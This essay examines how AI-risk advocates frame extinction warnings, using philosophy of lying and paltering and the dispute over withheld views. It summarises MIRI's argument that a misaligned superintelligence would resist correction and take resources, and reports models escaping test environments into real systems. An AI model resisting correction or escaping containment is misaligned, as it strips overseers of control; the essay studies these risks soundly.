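# Candour and Strategic Framing in Public Communication about AI Risk

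## Who has warned about AI, and in what words

Public communication about AI risk is the effort by researchers, campaigners and AI companies to tell voters and lawmakers what could go wrong with artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns harms that are already happening or expected soon, such as fraud, job loss and harm to children. But some of the most cited scientists in the field think that future AI systems could kill every human being, and since 2023 they have said so in open letters, in newspapers and to legislators. People who share this fear have argued bitterly over how plainly to state it, and some who do not share it doubt that the warnings are honest.

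### What the warning is

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Speakers use the two terms interchangeably, which matters when they give probabilities. Both concerns are mostly about superintelligence, a kind of AI that does not exist yet and would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

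Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. People might use very capable AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to wreck infrastructure, or they might lose control of the AI itself.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, sets out one version of that second route step by step. It starts from the point that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The paper then argues that a system able to finish long, complicated tasks must also keep working towards an outcome when something gets in the way. Developers train today's systems by correcting their outward behaviour, and MIRI holds that they have no dependable method for giving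 a system one particular goal, or for checking afterwards which goal it has. Whatever the goal, a machine will almost always achieve more of it if it stays switched on and has more resources. A system far more capable than people, with a goal that nobody intended, would therefore tend to resist correction and take resources that humans need, even if it hated no one. The argument depends heavily on the claim about goals, because by the same reasoning a very capable system with good goals would be no threat. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

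*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates must have raised the mean. When the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question, the typical answer was around 50%, but these people had chosen to spend their time on the subject. Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more widely. Axios lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. It also lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

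Anyone who believes even the lower of these figures will find it awkward to say so in public, because it sounds like the plot of a film. Nothing of the kind has ever happened, so there are no past cases to count, and a speaker has to ask people to trust an argument. A demonstration will not settle it either. MIRI (2024) wrote in a plan for its public work that the abilities that worry it most cannot really be shown in a demo until it is too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. On evidence from before December 2025, the same experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ones. The following summer,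 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). These incidents make the fear less hypothetical, though they are still a long way from human extinction.

The people most worried about AI want to halt work that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on. A lawmaker who might accept a reporting rule on modest evidence will want much more evidence before accepting a halt.

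### The speakers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that theory was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute studied how to make such systems safe. By the end of 2020 its researchers judged that their latest programme had largely failed. By MIRI's account, it turned to policy and public argument in 2023.

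Two other non-profits organise public statements. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's spokesman, Chase Hardin (2026), calls it the world's oldest and largest AI think tank.

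By its own count, the lobbying group ControlAI has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and over 100 British lawmakers support its campaign to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI holds street protests over the same fear. The biggest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page on PauseAI's website, collects warnings from eminent people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, before the present AI boom.

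A smaller group of organisations studies how people respond to the messages. The Social Change Lab runs randomised trials in which people read about different AI harms and then report how willing they are to act. One trial in March 2026 had 3,467 British participants. The Seismic Foundation surveys the public about AI.

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn recur among the funders. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, disburses Moskovitz's fortune, and Tallinn partly finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ough (2026) notes in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that both men are also investors in Anthropic.

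The leaders of the AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have also warned that the technology could be catastrophic, even as they compete to build it.

### How the wording changed

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter was less specific about the danger, which it presented as a series of questions about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and "loss of control of our civilization". It did not use the word "extinction", so someone who thought extinction absurd could still sign it out of concern about jobs or propaganda. More than 31,000 people signed, but the labs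 did not pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and contains no other request. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The three chief executives who did seem very unlikely to have signed a statement that also told them to stop.

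CAIS explained in a preamble that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A researcher who worries alone may keep quiet for fear of looking like a crank. Speaking up is less risky once that researcher has seen Hinton's name on a public list and knows that colleagues have seen it too.

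The organisers also hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", according to *Statement on AI Extinction*. The Overton window is the range of political positions that people can voice without being dismissed as extreme. There is some evidence that it moved. Later in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI, whose chief executive attended, would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. Nobody knows how much the 22-word statement contributed to this. MIRI also credits the release of ChatGPT and the separate public statements of Hinton and Bengio.

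In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* accused colleagues in AI safety of lying to the public by staying silent for tactical reasons. In 2024, MIRI announced a communications strategy of speaking bluntly. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This goes much further than FLI's earlier request, which had a six-month limit. The statement itself names no harms. FLI listed them in a preamble that begins with economic obsolescence, moves on to lost freedoms and national security, and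 ends with "even potential human extinction".

People with very different views can sign a text like that. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. FLI's page of open letters gives a total of 134,015 signatures. The comments that Hardin collected at the launch show how much the signatories' reasons differed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke of a significant chance of human extinction, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Signatories also disagreed about what the statement was. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Either description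 is defensible, because the statement calls for a prohibition and also specifies when it may end, but the two would give listeners different ideas of what the campaigners want.

FLI released a poll of Americans on the same day, in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". If he got that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, he counted every undecided respondent as an opponent. The poll is also a limited guide to politics because it measured opinion but not salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others. Voters who agree with the 64% can still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as grocery prices.

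The argument reached its largest audience in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and issued a public warning, which more than 100 million people saw overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op", as Ough reports.

### Two opposite complaints

Critics of these warnings make two opposing complaints. The first is that advocates say less than they believe. MIRI wrote in 2024 that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public "the watered-down version". The evidence for this is mostly testimony about private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. The pause letter is consistent with this complaint, but its wording cannot show what its organisers thought.

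The other complaint is that advocates say more than they know. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. His own published figures have ranged from 10% to more than 50%. Sceptics also question the motives of AI companies that give warnings. Fortune mentions the suspicion that talk of a threat to humanity helps to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Ough describes critics who suspect a plan to bring on regulation so expensive that only today's rich firms could comply.

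Both complaints can be true of the same person. Suppose a campaigner privately thinks extinction is more likely than not. She understates her view if she tells a senator that AI is one serious risk among several. If she tells a rally that AI will certainly kill everyone, she claims more than she believes or knows. She could avoid both faults by saying that she thinks extinction is more likely than not, and that this is a judgement nobody can verify. Campaigners disagree about whether a senator or a crowd would act on such a statement.

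## Lying, misleading, withholding and framing

A campaigner can tell a senator less than she believes without lying to him or even misleading him. People who accuse each other of dishonesty about AI often use "lying" for several different things, which one invented case can illustrate. An adviser on AI policy thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction, mainly because people will lose control of it. She also worries, though less, that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon. She is about to meet a legislator's aide and has to decide how much of this to bring up.

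### Lying

The traditional definition of lying is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it (James Edwin Mahon, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Because this definition depends on what the speaker believes, a lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his captors by making up a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there. By the same reasoning, an adviser who sincerely reports a 30% chance of extinction is not lying, even if the real chance is close to zero.

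If the aide asks the adviser whether she worries that AI could kill everyone, and she says no even though she does, she is lying, whether or not the aide believes her.

Now suppose the aide asks what worries her most about AI, and she answers "bioweapons". Her answer is short for "Bioweapons worry me most", which she believes to be false. Mahon counts even a nod in answer to a question as a statement, so she has lied again. Many people in her position would not notice the lie, because bioweapons do worry her and the answer looks like mere emphasis. Her answer would be truthful if she thought that most of the extinction risk came from engineered pandemics. She would then have named the right danger and left out how bad she expects it to be.

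Philosophers disagree about what counts as lying. Some think a person can lie without trying to deceive, as when a defendant denies a crime that everybody in court knows he committed. Others count any attempt to deceive as lying, including a deliberate silence. Leahy and Alfour's charge that colleagues lied to the public by staying silent depends on this broader definition, because on the traditional one their silence alone was not a lie, even if it was wrong.

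### Misleading with true statements

Misleading is causing a false belief without saying anything one believes to be false. People can do it by accident. Doing it deliberately with true statements is called paltering. The standard example is Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense was accurate, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

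The adviser could also palter. If the aide asks what worries her most, she might reply that biologists keep telling her how much AI could help someone build a pathogen, and that this frightens her. Even if both statements are true, the aide will leave thinking that she has named her greatest fear.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) found in *Artful Paltering*, a series of negotiation experiments, that judgments of how bad paltering is depend heavily on who is asked. In one experiment, 258 people recruited online imagined buying or selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When the buyer asked about engine problems, the seller replied truthfully that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. People in the buyer's role then learned what the seller had left out. Both groups rated the seller's honesty, trustworthiness and deceptiveness, which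 the researchers combined into a single score from 1 (least ethical) to 7. Sellers rated their own conduct poorly, at 3.42 on average, but buyers rated it lower still, at 2.49.

The gap was larger when 98 pairs of people negotiated online over a piece of land. The buyer knew that a zoning change would soon make the land much more valuable, but the seller did not. The researchers told some buyers to answer any question about their plans with a true but evasive remark, such as saying they had only ever built housing. These buyers later rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew about the zoning change, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues attribute the difference to palterers thinking about whether their words were true while their targets think about the false impression.

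That explanation may be right, but the land experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems from those two numbers. Other buyers, who were told to answer directly and honestly, rated themselves at 6.1, while their sellers rated them at 4.6. This gap is also considerable. It was somewhat smaller than the gap for palterers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.081). A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. People may overrate their own honesty whatever they do, and paltering may add only a little to the gap.

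The experiments give clearer evidence of how targets compare a palter with a lie. When 155 people imagined having sold land to a buyer who had answered honestly, paltered or lied, they rated how unethical the answer was at 3.24 for honesty, 4.30 for paltering and 4.61 for lying. The difference between paltering and lying could have been due to chance. In a face-to-face version with 80 students, sellers' trust in the buyer fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale when they learned of a palter and by 2.24 when they learned of a lie. An adviser who palters to keep her conscience clear should therefore expect to lose nearly as much trust as she would by lying if the aide finds out.

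Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, has been accused of fabricating data in several other articles, as the Prindle Institute's *Honesty in Academia* recounts. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the data for this paper, is somewhat reassuring. Three of Gino's four co-authors state there that she collected data only for a preliminary survey of 184 executives, and the fourth did not know. In that survey, 52% of the executives admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations. The experiments with cars and land do not rely on the survey.

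Philosophers disagree about whether paltering is morally better than lying, though Jennifer Saul notes in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that all sides accept the distinction between lying and misleading. Saul thinks the distinction mostly does not matter morally. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she argues that if all else, including the intention, is the same, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. *Better lie* goes further and argues that misleading is usually worse, because the misleader exploits the listener's willingness to work out what a cooperative speaker must mean. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the common view that lying is worse. He argues that the two damage a speaker's credibility differently, since people who catch someone misleading them can still trust what that person actually asserts.

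By Webber's reasoning, if the adviser palters but never says anything she believes to be false, the aide can still get the truth from her by asking a sufficiently direct question. But the aide has to know that she palters and does not lie. The students' loss of trust suggests that people do not distinguish between paltering and lying when they feel tricked, although nobody asked the students whether they would still believe the buyer's plain assertions.

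### Withholding and framing

Withholding means not stating a belief one holds. Normally it cannot be a lie, because the speaker makes no statement, but it can be one when a convention makes silence count as an answer. Mahon describes a 1987 Californian case in which a court asked prospective jurors to raise their hands in response to certain questions. Eric Luis Meza kept his hand down, the court took that as a "no", and he was found guilty of perjury.

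Silence can mislead even when it is not a lie. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. This condition matters because being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Suppose an adviser meets with an aide and doesn't say what she thinks about the risk of extinction from AI. An aide who leaves without knowing her view is merely ignorant. If the aide leaves convinced that she thinks the risk is nonsense, the aide is mistaken, and the adviser's silence may be the cause.

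Suppose the meeting is about bioweapons and the adviser talks only about bioweapons. She withholds her view on extinction, but she misleads no one, because the agenda explains her silence and gives the aide no reason to infer anything from it. But if the aide sums up by saying, "So once we've dealt with bioweapons, the worst is behind us", and the adviser doesn't correct this, she allows a false belief to form about the subject she was there to advise on.

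The adviser is also using strategic framing, which means choosing which true things to say, and in what words, for their expected effect on the audience. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use the term "emphasis framing" for stressing some considerations over others, which changes the ones people have in mind when they form an opinion. All speech involves some of this, since nobody can say everything at once. When the adviser opens with bioweapons because the legislator sits on a health committee, she gives the aide true information in a useful order. This misleads only if the aide takes the order for the adviser's own ranking of the dangers.

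Wording can also mislead. If the adviser says that AI "could cause serious harm", this is true, because extinction is serious harm. But people expect a speaker to use the strongest words that fit, so the aide will probably picture something like a large industrial accident.

If the adviser has published her full view, that makes some difference, because the aide can look it up and the adviser is plainly not trying to hide it. However, an aide who has not read her article will draw the same conclusions in the meeting as one whose adviser never wrote anything. Publication is a good reason to think that her silence about extinction is innocent when the subject is bioweapons, but it would not excuse her if she told the aide she had no such fear.

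Her remaining option is to say that she has larger worries than bioweapons and offer to explain them. This nearly meets a standard that Messinger and Critch propose in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*. They compare a person or organisation to an onion, in which each layer should hide what is inside it without misleading anyone about it. People who get further in may learn new things, but should not be shocked by the kind of thing they learn. "I usually treat my health information as private" is an acceptable outer layer for someone with gout, but not for someone who secretly deals in cocaine. By this standard, "larger worries" is a little too vague, because the aide may think the adviser means unemployment. Adding "about whether we survive this" would make that misunderstanding much less likely.

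### Four tests

Speakers are poor judges of their own palters, so the adviser needs a firmer test than her own sense of having behaved well. She can start with what the aide asked. A direct question leaves little room for innocent silence, and speakers seem to feel this. In another of the car experiments by Rogers and colleagues, 255 people imagined having paltered about the engine. They rated their own conduct at 2.74 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about it and 3.41 if not. (The paper's abstract attributes this judgement to the people being misled, but everyone in the experiment was playing a seller.) Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced a question much like the aide's at a US Senate hearing in 2023. If the adviser does not want to answer, she can say so, but she cannot honestly answer a different question and hope that nobody notices.

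She should then ask what the aide in particular will infer. An innocent interpretation of her words does not help if the aide will not think of it. This is the test of the four that determines whether she has misled anybody, and it is the hardest to apply because she has to guess what someone else will think.

An easier test is whether she would mind if the aide read her full view on the way home. If she would, she has probably been relying on the aide not knowing it. The test is imperfect because she could have misled nobody and still mind for another reason, such as fear of looking like a crank.

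The last test is whether her message stays the same for other audiences, as ControlAI also advises. Her emphasis can change, and she need not discuss rogue AI in a meeting on hospital preparedness, but her account of what she believes, and how strongly, should stay the same. If she tells a donor that extinction is her overriding concern and tells the aide that it is bioweapons, one of those statements is false. Outsiders can apply this test by comparing transcripts, but somebody who tells everyone the same lie will pass it.

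### Meta-honesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder, tried to solve a related problem in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He had long followed a rule of never saying anything literally false, but could not promise to follow it without exception. Almost everyone agrees that it is right to lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in the attic. Refusing to confirm or deny anything would not work there, since the refusal would arouse suspicion.

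Yudkowsky proposes a code of honesty under which people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should answer frankly whenever somebody asks in what circumstances they would lie. These questions must stay hypothetical, and nobody may use them to fish for a particular secret. Anyone who adopts the code should be willing to defend every exception in public. Yudkowsky insists that being open about when they would lie does not give people permission to do it.

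The aide could use this by asking the adviser, "Would you ever give a legislator's office a milder version of your views?" Under the code she would have to tell him. If she said yes, he would know to press her, and if she said no, he could put more weight on everything else she told him.

*Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply from 2019, objects that outright lies are a small part of the problem, since people can deceive in so many other ways that they rarely need to lie. The essay imagines a scientist whose boss wants a report discrediting an excellent new metal. The scientist writes only sentences that are literally true, such as that a fissure "may" appear after heavy use and that some unknown reaction "cannot be entirely discounted", but the report as a whole is a fraud. The essay suggests that a strict rule against lying may even train clever people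 to mislead, and let them feel honest while they do it.

Yudkowsky would not describe the code that way, and the objection does not entirely defeat it, because his opening summary covers circumstances in which a person would "lie or mislead". An adviser who took that wording seriously would have to admit her palters too. But she would have to do so only if the aide asked, and very few legislators' aides have heard of meta-honesty. In ordinary political meetings, it is more useful for the adviser to ask herself what the aide will infer, since she can do that without his help.

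### Who has to volunteer their view

Nobody has to tell everyone everything they believe. How much a person should volunteer depends partly on their role, because listeners draw different conclusions about different speakers from the same silence.

Legislators call an expert witness because they cannot assess the subject themselves. If she testifies about the dangers of AI and mentions only bioweapons, they will reasonably assume that she knows of nothing worse. So she should raise extinction even if nobody asks, unless the hearing is so narrow that its scope explains the omission. Legislative aides know that lobbyists choose their points for effect, so they infer little from what a lobbyist leaves out. A lobbyist must still answer questions truthfully, but has less of a duty to volunteer points the client would rather omit. When a private citizen writes to a representative about chatbots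 and children without mentioning extinction, nobody will infer anything from the omission.

People who work on AI risk are often experts and lobbyists at once. The adviser may want a new law, but she got the meeting because the aide thinks she understands AI. If he is listening to her as an expert, she has to meet the expert's standard, whatever her job title.

Another reason to speak up has little to do with honesty. A man who knows a bridge is about to collapse and silently watches a car drive towards it deceives nobody, but he still ought to shout. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30% may have a similar duty, even if her silence would mislead no one. How strong that duty is depends on whether speaking would help, which is much less obvious for AI than for a bridge.

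People who do not state their full beliefs can also make it harder for others to be honest, as one participant agreed in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue prompted by the accusations of lying. A private citizen who keeps quiet does very little such harm. But if three expert witnesses in a row talk only about bioweapons, the fourth will sound like an extremist for mentioning extinction, even if all four privately agree.

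## Withholding one's real estimate of the danger

In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe Alfour talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting AI development, and kept hearing the same reasoning. The people who gave it wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But a stop seemed infeasible to them, and they thought that if they asked for one, they would look extreme and nobody would listen to them on more modest measures. So they argued for the modest measures and didn't mention that they wanted a stop, while taking care not to say anything false.

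### The charge

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour argue that this is both dishonest and self-defeating. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if it continues.
2. They do not say so in public, and they talk much more about milder measures.
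3. Listeners therefore conclude that most of the field does not want a stop.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive.
5. The silence also raises the price of speaking for everybody else.

If the last step is right, speakers who withhold their real estimate for tactical reasons have misjudged the politics, since a stop looks infeasible partly because the people who want one keep treating it as infeasible. Leahy and Alfour tell anyone who feels trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

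Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which an AI company sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the conditions under which it would have to pause. They complained that AI safety people promoted these policies much more loudly than their belief that AI development should stop. Opponents could then tell Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that the experts had found an acceptable way to carry on.

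The essay called Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and had helped develop the idea of RSPs, "the loudest silence". It criticised ARC for calling its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Dario Amodei for presenting a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. It accused all of them, along with people around Open Philanthropy and unnamed company leaders who privately wanted a stop, of lying for personal gain in the form of influence. Anyone who did want a stop could refute the charge by saying so publicly.

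### The replies

Christiano replied under the essay that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He linked to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), a post he had written the week before at the request of several people. In it, he wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately". This is very close to the sentence Leahy and Alfour had challenged people to write.

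In the rest of the post, however, Christiano disagreed with them. He thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to danger. He also thought that a pause in the West alone might push development into laxer countries, and that very good RSPs, backed by governments and international agreements, might cut the risk tenfold.

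Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Anthropic's president, also stated his views publicly, in *We're Not Ready* (2023), after a number of people asked for a clear position on a pause in AI development. He would have chosen a worldwide pause if the decision had been his alone, but was less sure about a partial one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had praised pause advocacy in *RSPs are pauses done right* but complained that it had no coherent policy. He then added that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, though he saw no great value in getting everyone to say such things.

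These replies support the claim that many people in the field would welcome a stop if they could have one, but weaken the claim that they were hiding this view, at least for the three who answered. The essay may have prompted some of them to state their views sooner, but Christiano had written his post before it appeared.

Several readers objected to the word "lying". *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, defines a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. This definition covers accidents and silence, which weakens the original accusation, because a person who misleads by accident is not a coward. Another reader applied the essay's standard to its own phrase "lying for personal gain". Most people who hear the phrase will picture somebody selfish, but the essay offers little evidence that the accused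 wanted influence for selfish ends. The phrase therefore predictably leads people to believe something that Leahy and Alfour had not shown.

A more substantial objection came from a reader who compared the RSP supporters to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because $15 might pass. This is not dishonest unless the campaigner conceals the preference for $20. The comparison is fair, but it does not settle the dispute, because Leahy and Alfour's complaint was that people did conceal what they really wanted. A voter who hears only about $15 may reasonably think the campaigner would be satisfied with it.

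In the discussion under Christiano's post, one participant worried about purity tests, arguing that climate scientists would not help their cause if everybody expected them to endorse the end of capitalism because it would in theory reduce emissions. Others replied that nobody has to endorse a stop as policy, and that someone can say in a single statement that a global stop would work best but another measure has a better chance in practice. The first participant doubted that the general public would follow so much nuance. That doubt is probably right about a slogan, but much less convincing about a policy paper, whose readers deal with first and second preferences all the time.

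### When the speaker's estimate is lower than the accuser assumes

The first step of the argument combines a view about the danger with a view about the remedy, but people can hold one without the other. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if companies carry on as they are and at 4% if governments impose strict safety rules, and so campaign for the rules. Leahy and Alfour, who expect much less from such rules, may assume that she wants a stop but is afraid to say so. But she is asking for the policy she believes in, and listeners who conclude that she does not think a stop necessary have understood her correctly.

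This seems to describe some of the people the essay criticised. One reader objected that many of them expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. The reader also thought that well-run RSPs under a regulator could bring it below 5%. These forecasts may be far too optimistic, and another researcher told Christiano that his tenfold reduction seemed "wild". But an optimistic forecast is at worst a mistake, and people have no duty to disclose a belief they do not hold.

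The researcher in the example is still obliged to tell her listeners about the 30%. If she praises the rules but never says how bad she thinks things are without them, people may think her concerns are mild. Christiano had largely met this obligation. His estimate was public enough for a campaign against RSPs to use it. At about the time of the essay, ControlAI had a truck driving round London's Parliament Square with a video of him giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He also came close to agreeing with his accusers about how the public would understand the name "responsible scaling". He conceded that it could give a false sense of security, since a private company that causes even a 1% risk of extinction is hardly responsible.

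It is uncertain how many people hide their estimates. One commenter, who had talked to a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating grants, had the impression that many promoted regulation by talking about bioweapons when they were more worried about AI takeover. The commenter also guessed, while admitting to having no specific evidence, that these people might deny the greater worry if asked directly. Another reader, who favoured an immediate stop, said that many of the people they knew seemed confused rather than secretive. A third reported that most serious people in the field openly believed that the world should shut AI development down but cannot, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely. People with those beliefs may say little in public because they do not know what to recommend.

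The readers disagreed about one public case. A US senator asked three witnesses, including Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arrive. The first two played the possibility down. Matheny replied that the question was difficult and that he did not know. Some readers took this as an honest answer about timing. Others, who assumed from his career that he took extinction seriously, thought he had avoided the question. None of them knew what he privately believed, so this evidence does not show that his answer was dishonest. But if he did think the risk was serious, his answer misled the committee, because senators who had just heard two witnesses dismiss the danger would naturally take a third witness's vagueness for mild agreement.

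### Soares's case for courage

Leahy and Alfour think that people should be honest even if honesty makes catastrophe more likely. MIRI refuses on principle to ask for less than it thinks necessary, but MIRI's Nate Soares argues that honesty usually doesn't increase the danger. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he claims that speakers who seem embarrassed to mention extinction teach their audience that the belief is embarrassing, and that speakers get a more serious hearing when they treat it as a serious and widely shared concern. Unlike Leahy and Alfour's moral rule, this claim could be shown to be wrong by evidence.

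Soares also argues that people should name the danger that actually worries them. In examples he gave under the essay, it is courageous to say "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" if you believe it, and cowardly to say "Even if you think the chance is very small, it's worth focusing on" if you think the chance is large. This kind of courage can be polite. Soares suggests telling a senator that he need not agree and that the two of them can work together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

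Soares's best story comes from a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process might begin within three years.

The other evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a slight personal connection to them also responded well. Most strangers they emailed did not reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

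The dinner is good evidence that the guests had misjudged the official. It is very weak evidence about the effect of sounding embarrassed, because the official already held the view and nobody had to persuade him. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the story is evidence about which beliefs are well received, but not about how to express them. The endorsements are limited in a similar way, because everyone who praised the book had read the same blunt text and nobody had read a more apologetic version. Separating the effect of manner from that of content would require giving the same message confidently to some listeners and sheepishly to others. ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers are a larger body of experience, but they do not include that comparison either.

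Soares also discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they were not. The legislature weakened the bill further, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and he quotes Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance attacking AI regulation in those terms. He asks why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both explanations. In the discussion he added that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, a trade-off he thinks was worth making.

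### Objections to the case for courage

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought they should not treat a belief as obvious when the audience disagrees that it is. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they no longer feel socially permitted to say "actually that's not obvious". Shlegeris recommends stating the concern plainly while signalling which parts are contentious. Soares mostly accepted this and said that he did not want anyone to feign certainty. This does not fit easily with his advice to ask a dismissive listener what they think they know that the Nobel laureates don't. That question may win an argument, but it also makes listeners feel impertinent for doubting. Another reader noticed that most of Soares's good examples begin from "I think" or "my model", which leaves the listener free to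 disagree.

The two also differed over how common timidity is. Soares suggested that researchers who spend their time arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% sound hesitant in front of officials and forget that they all consider the situation reckless. Shlegeris said he knew nobody who lacked the courage of their convictions for that reason. Soares said most people in his meetings with officials lacked that courage. Neither had counted cases, and they may know different people.

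Someone who puts the risk at 25% may also have an honest reason not to join calls to stop AI. One participant in that position said that an effort to stop AI could go wrong in many ways, and compared it to Iranian leftists' calls for an end to the Shah's regime. The leftists had a point about the regime, but they did not want what replaced it. A person with this view who announced "this is ridiculous and should stop" would be overstating their view to sound brave.

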